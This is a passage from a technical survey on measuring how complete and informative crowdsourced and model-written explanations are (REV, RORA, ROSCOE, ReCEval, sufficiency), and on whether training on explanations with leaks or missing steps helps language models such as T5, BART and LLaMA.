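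REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If the explanation raises the probability of the label from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the explanation only repeats b, the probability hardly changes and REV is near zero. An explanation that points to a different answer gets a negative score.

Although b already contains the answer, the evaluator does not receive the list of options, so for a multiple-choice question it still has to identify which words in b are the label.

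The e-SNLI explanation about the man leaning over a truck is almost identical to the baseline REV would use for that pair, so REV should score it close to zero.

The average scores for human explanations, and for explanations that a model wrote after seeing the correct label, were:

| Dataset | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 |

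ECQA's explanations score more than three times as high as CoS-E's for questions from the same test, seemingly because ECQA had stricter writing rules. Chen and colleagues attribute e-SNLI's low score to explanations that follow templates such as "A implies B". The baseline, b, may also contribute. For e-SNLI, it is a sentence like "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", in which "indicates" already points to entailment and leaves little for any explanation to add.

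As a check on REV, crowd workers judged how much information was added by explanations for 230 ECQA questions. Their ranking of four sets of explanations, one human-written and three model-written, matched REV's. The simulatability and LAS rankings reversed the order of two of the model-written sets.

An explanation can have a high REV and still be incomplete, because REV measures how much the explanation adds to a restatement, not whether it includes every step needed to reach the label. QuaRTz scores highest, although its explanations leave a step for the reader to supply.

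REV also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues replaced the explanations for 250 ECQA answers with unrelated sentences that contained the answer. The average score fell from 1.14 to 0.26, as it should. But for a question about where to put a car near a house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, close to the human explanation's 0.48.

### Training the evaluator to ignore leaks

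Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to stop the evaluator from using leaked cues at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small, simple classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A model this simple can hardly learn to reason, so those words are mostly giveaways.
2. Have another model rewrite the giveaways to suit each possible label in turn and leave the rest of the explanation alone. Each explanation then has one version for every label.
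3. Train the evaluator to predict the true label from all the versions, with a penalty for relying on cues that work in some versions but not in others.

A phrase such as "the answer is true" now accompanies the right label in one version and the wrong label in another, so the evaluator gains nothing by using it. The final score is the average of

log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)

where p is this evaluator and p₀ is a model that sees only the input.

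Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation is that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They also made three texts that leak the answer: the facts followed by "The answer is True", a restatement that merges the question and answer, and "The answer is True" by itself. A good measure should give similar scores to the two texts that contain the facts, and much lower scores to the two that don't.

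| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Only RORA passes. Simulatability is as high for the bare answer as for the facts with the answer attached. REV gives the facts a negative score and the bare answer a positive one, because with only two possible labels, restating the answer nearly reveals which label is right. REV does better on ECQA, where every question has its own options. There, the human explanations score 0.284 and the bare answers score −0.010.

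RORA also matches human ratings better than REV does, though the correlation is still modest. Across individual StrategyQA explanations, the correlation with crowd workers' ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. The result depends on how strong the researchers make the penalty in step 3. If it is too strong, the evaluator stops using useful information as well, and every score falls towards zero.

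RORA solves leakage but does not detect gaps. Jiang and colleagues note that the StrategyQA explanations list the essential facts but do not spell out the reasoning steps. For example, the explanation about Chuck Norris omits the step that he can do what people can do. An evaluator that infers this step itself will still give the list a good score.

### Measures for longer solutions

A score for the whole explanation cannot show where in a ten-step solution the gap is. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, introduced 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning, one of them specifically for missing steps. It needs a reference, meaning another solution to the same problem that is known to be complete. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers (a vector) so that steps with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors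 is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the reference has steps u₁, …, u_K and the solution has steps s₁, …, s_N, then

missing-step score = minᵢ [1 + maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

The formula finds the closest match in the solution for each reference step, and the worst of these matches determines the score. Suppose the reference for the truck pair has three steps, and their best matches in the worker's explanation have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The step with 0.3 is that someone who leans over a vehicle rests part of the body on it. This step has the worst match, so the score is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65.

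Scoring an explanation against a reference is difficult because the human explanation is the only one in most datasets and would have to serve as its own reference. Even with a separate reference, the score will not reveal a missing step if the reference's writer skipped it too, and a solution that takes a different but valid route will seem to have steps missing.

Golovneva and colleagues tested their scores on correct solutions they had deliberately damaged and on model-written solutions that experts had marked for errors. On the damaged solutions, the best score for each dataset usually correlated above 0.9 with the presence of an error. On the expert-marked ones, the best correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. These are the highest values across all error types, and they come from scores that do not use a reference, so they do not show how well the missing-step score works. The researchers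 also found that thresholds do not carry over between datasets, so one that separates good solutions from bad ones in one dataset may classify nearly every solution in another as bad.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, do without a reference and treat a solution as an informal proof. They split each step into premises p and a conclusion c, and measure the link between them in two ways. The strict way uses a model trained to recognize entailment, which gives the probability that p entails c. For the relaxed way, they train one model to generate c from p and another to generate it from nothing, and calculate

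log g(c | p) − log g′(c)

The relaxed version allows for the fact that people often leave out a premise in a step that is otherwise correct. In one of the paper's examples, one step of a model's reasoning is that gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the moon to orbit the earth. The step leaves out the premise that the moon orbits the earth. A strict test should mark the step down for this, but a relaxed test may not, because the conclusion is easy to guess from the stated premise.

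Both tests use only the premises within the step, so the strict test would count the fact about the moon as missing even if it appeared two lines earlier. A separate check uses the earlier lines, but it tests for contradictions rather than support.

Another ReCEval score measures how much each step raises the probability of the final answer, given the steps before it. Padding scores low, but a step that skips reasoning and jumps to the answer can score high. The whole solution gets the score of its weakest step, so filling a gap with several small steps could lower the score, because each adds only a little to the probability.

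On solutions with planted errors, ReCEval detected invented facts better than ROSCOE's scores did, with a correlation of 0.89 versus 0.62. ReCEval's correlation with human judgement of the overall quality of solutions to school mathematics problems was only 0.36. Prasad and colleagues did not test it on missing steps, so these figures do not show how well it finds gaps.

### Sufficiency of highlights

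The gaps in a highlight are words that the annotator should have selected but did not. The usual measure is sufficiency, which compares a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from the highlight h alone. In the version that Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use,

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | h))

where ŷ is the label that the model predicts from the full text. A score of 1 means that the model is at least as confident with the highlight alone. If its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.25, sufficiency is 0.3.

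Carton and colleagues applied this measure to human highlights from six datasets and found that many score poorly. In the item about the release year of *No Way Out*, the annotator did not highlight the album's title. The highlighted words therefore do not show what came out in 1997, and their sufficiency is 0.005.

A low score can also result from a weakness in the model. For one e-SNLI contradiction pair, the annotator highlighted "sits" in the premise and "laying" in the hypothesis, which is enough for a person to recognize the contradiction. Sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that someone who is sitting is not lying down. The model can also make a score too high. A harmless comment with no highlighted words scored 0.971 because the model predicts "no attack" even when given no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score so that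 an empty highlight gets zero.

Removing words also leaves fragments unlike anything in the model's training data. Training a model on highlights alone significantly raised its accuracy on e-SNLI highlights, so some of the apparent gap had come from the unfamiliar format.

Sufficiency would be useful to dataset builders if it predicted which highlights help a model learn. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets. They trained each model with and without a penalty for attention to words outside the human highlight. On average, the highlights improved results on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model.

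Sufficiency did not reliably predict which datasets would benefit. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient highlights tended to benefit more, but with only six datasets, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. The other three models showed little or no relationship.

The results for individual examples went against the hypothesis, as the models tended to do better on examples with insufficient highlights, where the surrounding words mattered most. In the task where highlights had helped BERT most, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of examples with the least sufficient highlights than on the tenth with the most sufficient. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding text rather than the value of the highlight, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact".

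Some of this pattern follows from the study's formula, which subtracts the probability of the correct label given the highlight from its probability given the full text. The difference can be large only if the model was already confident in the correct label from the full text, so the model will get examples with very insufficient highlights right. Even so, the study doesn't support using sufficiency to choose training data. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently.

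### The score depends on the evaluator

All these measures share a problem, which the QuaRTz question about a box of feathers and a box of bricks makes plain. The explanation gives the rule about density and weight but not the premise that bricks are denser than feathers. Imagine four evaluators answering many questions like this one, each with two options:

| What the evaluator can do | Question only | With the rule | With the rule and the missing premise |
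|---|---|---|---|
| Knows neither fact and cannot combine two sentences | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows neither fact but can combine them | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Knows which materials are denser, but not the rule | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows both facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simulatability of the rule is 0, 0, 50 and 0 points across the four evaluators. The weakest evaluator gives a score of zero because it cannot use even a complete explanation, which makes every explanation look as if it had a gap. The strongest also gives zero, since it can do without the explanation and therefore never seems to be missing anything. The third fills the gap from its own knowledge and gives the incomplete explanation the top score.

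Only the second evaluator reveals the gap, and only when someone adds the missing premise m and compares the results:

Acc(y | x, r, m) − Acc(y | x, r)

This difference is a better measure of a gap than simulatability, but somebody has to find m first.

The choice of evaluator can change whether explanations appear to help. Hase and colleagues found that human explanations in e-SNLI had a LAS of 4.3 points with T5-Base, which suggests that they help, but −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large, a bigger model, which suggests that they do not. The two margins of error do not overlap. RoBERTa may have needed less help, but the models also differ in other ways, including how they were trained.

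The same researchers also did the evaluator's task themselves on 600 examples. In 159 of these, T5 had been wrong without the explanation and right with it. The explanation made no difference for the researchers in 104 of those 159, often because they could already answer from the input.

RORA's results fit the idea that a stronger evaluator fills gaps in explanations. With T5-Base as the evaluator, the bare lists of facts from StrategyQA scored 0.115 and explanations by GPT-4 scored 0.283. With DeBERTa, a stronger evaluator, the scores were 0.381 and 0.474. The difference narrowed, perhaps because DeBERTa could supply the steps between the facts. When Chen and colleagues tested REV with four evaluators, the scores varied but the ranking of the four sources of explanations stayed the same. Rankings may therefore be safer to report than absolute scores.

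An evaluator's own knowledge can hide a gap between an explanation and its label, but when the explanation is a highlight, a stronger evaluator can also make the gap look larger. Carton and colleagues found lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models, in five of six datasets. This is probably because the simpler models treat a text more or less as a bag of separate words, so they lose little when the context is removed. RoBERTa uses the relations between words, and a highlight breaks many of these.

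Logical validity avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the reader. An explanation is complete if the input and the explanation together entail the label (x, r ⊨ y). Annotators may still disagree about whether an explanation meets this standard, but they are all applying the same one. The drawback is that the standard is strict, and more than half of the explanations in the human audit failed it. A model trained to recognize entailment, like the one in ReCEval, doesn't solve this problem because it learns from people's judgements about sentence pairs, and people accept inferences that aren't logically valid, such as that a man who leans over a truck is touching it.

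The two approaches are closer than they look. Let K be everything the reader already knows. An explanation is complete *for that reader* if

x, r, K ⊨ y

If K is empty, this is strict validity. If K contains enough to get from x to y directly, no explanation is needed and none can have a gap. An automatic score uses whatever K the evaluator learned in training, which nobody can list. For WorldTree, Jansen and colleagues instead chose the reader's level of knowledge in advance.

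If an evaluator is much stronger than the model being trained on an explanation, it may approve the explanation despite a gap that the model cannot fill.

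## Do crowdsourced explanations help the models trained on them?

Crowdsourced explanations help mainly when the model also receives a human-written explanation with every new question. When the model has to answer from the question alone, or write an explanation itself, training on explanations has usually lowered its accuracy. The experiments on crowdsourced explanations date mostly from 2020 to 2023 and used models of 140 to 774 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Two studies from 2025 used models of up to 32 billion parameters, but language models, not people, wrote the explanations.

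### How readers rated CoS-E and ECQA

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) first showed crowd workers 120 questions with the correct answers and the CoS-E and ECQA explanations side by side. Three workers per question judged which explanations added background knowledge that helps to answer the question and which gave the answer away, and the majority decided.

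The researchers then ran two indirect tests on 100 questions. In one, workers saw only the explanation and the answer options and tried to guess the answer. In the other, they chose whether they would give somebody who lacked the background knowledge the crowdsourced explanation or a restatement that merged the question with its answer, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants."

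| Result | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| Gives the answer away | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Workers guessed the answer from it | 43% | 78% |
| Workers preferred it to a restatement | 3% | 73% |

For CoS-E, workers rejected both the explanation and the restatement 92% of the time. (The paper's abstract and introduction give other percentages for background knowledge, which disagree with each other and with its tables. The figures here are from the tables.)

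The ratings are less reliable than they look. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for background knowledge and 0.26 to 0.30 for leakage. In a later round with the same 120 questions, workers compared each human explanation with one written by a model. The share of CoS-E explanations rated as containing background knowledge rose from 30.0% to 45.8%, while ECQA's share fell from 85.8% to 62.6%. The human explanations were the same in both rounds, so the ratings must have depended on the comparison with the model's explanations or on which workers were judging.

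One of the researchers also sorted all 1,221 explanations in the part of CoS-E that they used for testing:

| Background knowledge | Leaks the answer | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 59 (4.8%) | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" |
| Yes | Yes | 82 (6.7%) | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" |
| No | Yes | 547 (44.8%) | "discount shop retail shop" |
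| No | No | 533 (43.7%) | "This word is most relevant" |

Containing background knowledge is a looser standard than having no reasoning gap. The sentence about Mexico, which answers a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to get a great cup of coffee, counts as having background knowledge. But the reader still has to supply that Mexico is in North America, that people there speak Spanish, and that a country that grows a lot of coffee also serves good coffee. The 88% of explanations without any background knowledge leave every outside fact to the reader.

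### Giving the explanations to a model

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned T5-base (220 million parameters) on 9,741 CommonsenseQA questions. A chosen share of the training questions came with an explanation in the input, and the rest came without one. At test time, the model received either the question alone or the question with its human explanation. The accuracies for CoS-E, in percent, were:

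| Explanation at test time | No explanations in training | With 5% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, no leak | 40.7 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Background knowledge and leak | 46.3 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Leak only | 46.8 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Neither | 46.0 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| All CoS-E explanations | 46.1 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| None (question alone) | 57.0 | 53.8 | 48.2 |

The paper's best-known result is in the top row. Accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89% after training in which only one question in twenty had an explanation. This gain of 19 percentage points is the 47.22% relative increase given in the abstract.

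The starting figure makes the gain look larger than it is. It comes from a model that was trained without explanations and then given them at test time. The extra text lowered its accuracy over the whole test set from 57.0% to 46.1%. A fair comparison would use the same model's accuracy on this subset without explanations, but the table gives that accuracy only for the full test set. If the model did about as well on the subset as it did overall, the gain from 5% of the explanations was about three points. The subset also has only 59 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points.

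The result for training with all the explanations is more convincing, since 71.2% is 14 points above 57.0%. Background knowledge therefore probably helps, but leakage helps far more. When explanations leaked the answer, accuracy was at least 96%, whether or not they also contained background knowledge. Explanations with neither property left accuracy about the same as it would have been without them.

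The abstract's other figure, a 57.14% gain for ECQA, has the same problem because it is also measured from a model that had never seen an explanation. That model scored 54.95%, and training with 5% of the explanations raised the score to 86.35%. Measured from 57.0%, the rise is still 29 points. But people could guess the answer from 78% of ECQA explanations, so leakage may account for much of the gain.

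QuaRTz provides a cleaner test because its rules do not reveal the answer. T5-base got 70.9% of the questions right without rules and 81.5% when every training and test question came with its rule. Training with rules on 5% to 30% of the questions gave accuracies between 67.9% and 71.5%, no real improvement. These rules leave a step to the reader, so an explanation with a gap can still help a model that reads it.

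### A shortcut in the order of sentences

Sun and colleagues noticed that ECQA explanations always start with the correct option. For one question, the explanation begins "People waits in a reception area" and then rejects the motel, hotel, chair and hospital. A model can get the answer from the first sentence without using the rest.

To find out whether T5 did this, they shuffled the sentences in the explanations. A model trained on all the explanations in their original order scored 97.8% when the test explanations were also in that order and 76.3% when they were shuffled. A model trained on shuffled explanations scored 97.3% and 96.6% on the same two tests. So about 21 points of the first model's accuracy depended on sentence position.

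Shuffling the sentences removes only this shortcut. An ECQA explanation still names the right option and rejects the other four, so even a score of 96.6% does not show that the model followed an argument.

### When the explanation is missing at test time

New questions normally come without explanations, and models trained with explanations did badly without them. When tested on questions alone, T5-base scored 57.0% if it had also trained on questions alone. It scored 48.2% after training with all the CoS-E explanations, 38.1% after shuffled ECQA, and 31.4% after ECQA in its original order. Guessing would give 20%. People rated ECQA much higher than CoS-E, but it lowered the score more here, probably because its explanations made the question almost unnecessary.

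Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, found the same dependence. They also used T5-base, and compared three kinds of training on the first version of CoS-E and on ECQA:

| Training and testing | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69.5% | 57.2% |
| Explanation as extra input | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Model must write the explanation as well as the label | 64.6% | 51.3% |

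Yao and colleagues repeated the training with between 10% and 90% of the data. Once a model had learned to use explanations, more examples hardly improved it. They infer that training taught the model to rely on explanations but did not teach it the knowledge the explanations contain.

They conclude that even CoS-E's explanations, which earlier researchers had called noisy, are helpful to models. To measure this they propose a score called TREU. Let A(1, 1) be the accuracy of a model that gets explanations both in training and at test time, A(0, 1) the accuracy of one that gets them only at test time, and A(0, 0) the accuracy of one that never gets them. Then

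TREU = [A(1, 1) − A(0, 0)] + [A(0, 1) − A(0, 0)]

The second bracket is simulatability, and the first adds what the model gains from learning to use explanations. The T5 accuracies that Sun and colleagues report would give a TREU of about 11 points for CoS-E and 37 for ECQA in its original order. Both brackets measure accuracy with the explanation present, so leaks and shortcuts raise the score. The formula leaves out A(1, 0), the accuracy of a model trained with explanations but tested without them, even though Yao and colleagues found harm in that case.

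Two studies reached opposite results on whether ECQA explanations help a T5-base model that had not been trained on any. Yao and colleagues found that they clearly helped, while Sun and colleagues found that they lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 53.3%. The format may be one reason. Yao and colleagues introduced the explanation with "because", a word that would have been common in the ordinary text T5 was trained on, while Sun and colleagues used the label "explanation:".

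### Letting the model write its own explanation

A model can instead write the explanation itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5-base to compare the two designs that Camburu and colleagues had tried on e-SNLI. The joint model outputs the label and then an explanation. In the pipeline, one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from it. For CoS-E, the second network also received the answer options. The pipeline has 440 million parameters, twice as many as the joint model.

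| Dataset | Label only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.2% | 64.8% | 53.5% |
| CoS-E, later version | 61.8% | 55.6% | 45.5% |

Neither design beat a model trained on labels alone. The joint model writes its explanation after the label, so the explanation cannot help it choose the label. Any benefit would have to come from training on both tasks, and on CoS-E, learning to write explanations seems to have interfered with learning to predict labels.

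The weaker part of the pipeline is the network that writes the explanations. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the second network human explanations instead of generated ones, its accuracy rose to 97.7% on e-SNLI, 84.8% on the first version of CoS-E and 68.6% on the later one. When the network could also see the question, its accuracy rose further, to 98.7%, 90.4% and 80.8%. They conclude that a human explanation is often not enough on its own, particularly in CoS-E.

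That shortfall is not a reasoning gap, though, because a reader normally has the question too. The CoS-E explanation about a hamburger with friends makes sense as a reply to its question, but a network given only the explanation and three answer options must infer the question as well as the answer.

Sun and colleagues tried a version in which the second model does see the question. They trained one T5-base model to write explanations, using either CoS-E or ECQA, and trained another on its output. When given model-written explanations at test time, the second model scored 43.9% with CoS-E and 44.6% with ECQA, well below the 57.0% of a model that used no explanations. The generated explanations were often wrong. For a question about where adults use glue sticks, the model trained on CoS-E wrote "glue sticks are used at school", but the correct answer is an office.

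### Do explanations stop a model from using misleading cues?

Explanations could help a model without raising its accuracy on ordinary test questions. A model may get the right label for a bad reason, and an explanation might teach it a better one. In the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, for example, "sleeping" tends to occur with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment, so a model can do fairly well without comparing the two sentences.

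*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested this on six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. The researchers trained each model to give a label and then an explanation, and compared it with a model trained to give labels only. Their tests included a "hard" set of pairs whose cue words point to the wrong label.

Explanations tended to help when training data were scarce and to hurt when data were plentiful. For BART-base, the smallest model, accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 1.4 points with 1,000 training examples but fell by 4.5 points with 10,000 and by 2.8 with 100,000. Larger BART models did better. BART-large, with 400 million parameters, gained 2.0 points with 1,000 examples and did not show the same losses with more. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed, and most of the changes on the hard ones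 were no larger than the noise.

Two further experiments, each training BART-large on 1,000 examples, tested the role of the explanations' content. In one, Ross and colleagues shuffled the e-SNLI explanations so that each came with the wrong sentence pair. Accuracy on the hard pairs fell by 2.5 points instead of rising by 2.0. Any benefit therefore depends on each explanation matching its example, not on the extra writing practice.

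In the other experiment, they divided the ECQA explanations into parts. Training on the parts that only supported the right answer raised accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%. Training on those that only ruled out the wrong options lowered it by 4.1 points, and training on the full explanations, which do both, lowered it by 2.3. Ruling out the wrong options made the explanations worse training targets here, even though it made them more logically complete.

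Ross and colleagues suspected that length caused the losses, because the supporting explanations average 29 tokens and the other two kinds about 60. They cut the longer kinds to at most 96 tokens, the limit for the supporting ones, and still saw losses. But a 96-token limit leaves most of the longer explanations unchanged, so the experiment does not rule out length as the cause.

### Larger models and explanations by other models

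By 2025, researchers had mostly stopped paying people to write explanations for training, because a language model could produce hundreds of thousands of them. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 explain 20,000 examples for each of 18 tasks and kept only the explanations that reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned one version of LLaMA-2-7B to give only the answer and another to write the explanation before the answer.

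The explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. On four sets of mathematics problems they raised it by more than 40 points, and by 51 on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The losses were smaller, such as 9.2 points on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, or 4.7 when the researchers chose the best training settings for each version. The researchers saw the same split between tasks with other models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with explanations written by two stronger language models.

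Explanations helped most where the answer-only model did worst. Zhu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

gain in accuracy ≈ 0.67 − 0.80 × accuracy with answers only

By this formula, explanations help only on tasks where the answer-only model gets less than about 84% right. (The paper has a plus sign before the 0.80, but that would imply gains of more than 100 percentage points.) Part of the pattern is inevitable, since a model that already gets 95% right can improve by at most 5 percentage points but can get much worse.

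A control experiment suggests that the content of the explanations caused the losses. Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations for three tasks with about the same number of meaningless tokens. Accuracy returned to the level of answer-only training, so neither the longer output nor the extra computation caused the losses.

They then read 100 cases in which the model that wrote explanations was wrong and the answer-only model was right. In 57, the model's reasoning was illogical. In 18, it was off the point, as when the model classified a news item about a software company's conference as business instead of technology. In 23, it only repeated the problem, and in 2, the reasoning was sound but the answer contradicted it. These faults are in what the model wrote at test time and may not have been in its training data.

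Fine-tuning usually makes a model too confident. The explanations reduced this overconfidence on 12 of the 18 tasks, often with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 58 points to 4.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, looked at tasks that depend on reading more than on step-by-step reasoning, such as finding the topic of a text or a writer's stance. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets with 252,507 explanations. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, wrote them with the correct label in view, much as the e-SNLI workers had, and people revised some of them. The researchers then trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes in five ways. The averages over five tasks were:

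| What the model learned to produce | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Either one, in separate examples | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Either one, with a separate loss for each | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only the last method consistently beat label-only training. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the separate losses, which keep long explanations from outweighing short labels. Camburu and colleagues' weight α did the same in 2018. Some of the harm in the other experiments may come from how the models were trained rather than from what the explanations contain.

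The gain from the best method shrank from 3.6 points in the smallest model to 0.4 in the largest. Larger models also gained less on a type of task that they had not trained on. For reading comprehension, explanations raised the smallest model's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 80.8% to 81.4%.

Other results are more favourable. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a Mistral model learned to rate how natural a text sounds by training on one collection of texts. When the training data included explanations, the model's average error was lower on five of seven test collections and slightly higher on the other two.

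These studies provide little evidence on whether people write better training explanations than models do. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) directly compares the two on e-SNLI. Human explanations raised accuracy by 29 points over no explanations, and those from four language models raised it by 8 to 19 points. But human e-SNLI explanations nearly always leak the label, which may account for much of their advantage.

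### Why these results cannot settle the effect of missing steps

CoS-E and ECQA explain the same questions, but their explanations differ in more than completeness. According to Yao and colleagues, explanations average 9 tokens in the later version of CoS-E and 64 in ECQA. ECQA's explanations leak the answer about twice as often, put it first and discuss the wrong options. CoS-E's are more often irrelevant or ungrammatical. If a model does better with ECQA, any of these differences could be the reason, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of incomplete explanations.

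The four categories of CoS-E explanations separate leakage from background knowledge, but each category covers a different set of questions, and some sets may be harder than others. Shuffling explanations between examples, as Ross and colleagues did, removes all the relevant content at once. The two 2025 studies compare an explanation with no explanation. Both filtered or revised their explanations for correctness but didn't check whether each step followed from the one before.

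Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, removed measured amounts of text from one kind of human explanation, highlights. They used BERT on a reading-comprehension dataset called MultiRC. The model got 68% right from the full text and 74% from the highlighted sentences alone. The advantage disappeared once the researchers had deleted about 40% of the highlighted words, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Even when complete, about a quarter of the highlights led the model to a wrong answer, and it would have got 27% of those questions right from the full text.

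Carton and colleagues made these deletions at test time, and they deleted random words rather than steps in an argument. To learn how a missing step affects training, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on the full explanations and once with a step deleted, changing nothing else.

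## What does a missing step do to a model in training?

When an explanation skips a step, the model has to learn to produce the next line without it, so one hard prediction replaces several easy ones. In one experiment, deleting three lines from each training solution lowered a model's score on school mathematics problems from 68% to 40%.

### One hard token

Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, throws away 15 burnt rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? A complete solution has three lines:

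1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 96 − 15 = 81
3. 81 ÷ 3 = 27

Training raises the probability of each token, given the problem and the tokens before it. In line 2, the model can copy "96" from line 1 and "15" from the problem. It has to choose the minus sign and, after "96 − 15 =", do one subtraction with both numbers already written.

If the writer leaves out line 2, the token after line 1 is "81". To predict it, the model has to choose subtraction, find the 15 and subtract it from 96, all within the fixed amount of computation that a language model does for each token. The rest of line 3 is no harder than before, because dividing by 3 is a single operation once 81 is written down.

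Some invented probabilities show what happens to the training objective:

| Token after line 1 | Complete solution | Line 2 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.95 | |
| − | 0.90 | |
| 15 | 0.95 | |
| = | 0.99 | |
| 81 (end of line 2) | 0.95 | |
| 81 (start of line 3) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.32 | −2.30 |

In the shortened solution, nearly all the error falls on one token. Training then pushes up the probability of "81", and the model can get there in three ways:

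- It can learn to do the subtraction internally, which also works on new problems.
- It can memorise that this problem goes with 81, which is useless for any other problem.
- It can pick up a surface cue. Bags come out whole, so the number is probably a little below 96 and divisible by 3. That favours 81, but also 93, 90, 87 and 84.

On a single example, all three raise the same term in the sum. Only variety across many examples favours the method that generalises.

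A gap also changes what the model writes later. After training on solutions like this one, it will tend to jump from the first line to the third on new problems. It may be able to subtract correctly when it writes the subtraction out, but it has learned to skip that step. If it writes 83 instead of 81, it then divides 83 by 3 and gets the wrong answer. So a gap can lower the score of a model that already had the skill.

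Measurements of real training data suggest that the tokens that matter most are those where the reasoning turns. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, studied reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Even before training on the traces, the model they tested gave more than half of the tokens a probability above 90%. The tokens it predicted less well were mostly words at a turn, such as "Thus" and "Perhaps". For a sample of these words in traces by the model DeepSeek-R1, training raised the typical probability from about 3% to 22%. The minus sign in line 2 of the baker's solution is a turn of this kind, so deleting that line removes the model's direct practice in choosing the operation.

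### Jumps between things that rarely occur together

Writing out a step can help a model even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to which facts appear together in the training data. They use the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely gives the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages has seen France mentioned with Paris, and Paris with an oceanic climate, so it answers the question better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris".

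They proved a version of this for a simple case. The assumptions are:

- The world is a chain of variables, each of which depends only on the one before.
- The training data show only neighbouring pairs from the chain.
- The model minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards treating all values as equally likely.

Under these assumptions, estimating a distant variable through the intermediate variables is always less biased than predicting it directly. The distant pair never appears together in the training data, so the model's direct estimate gives all values equal probability.

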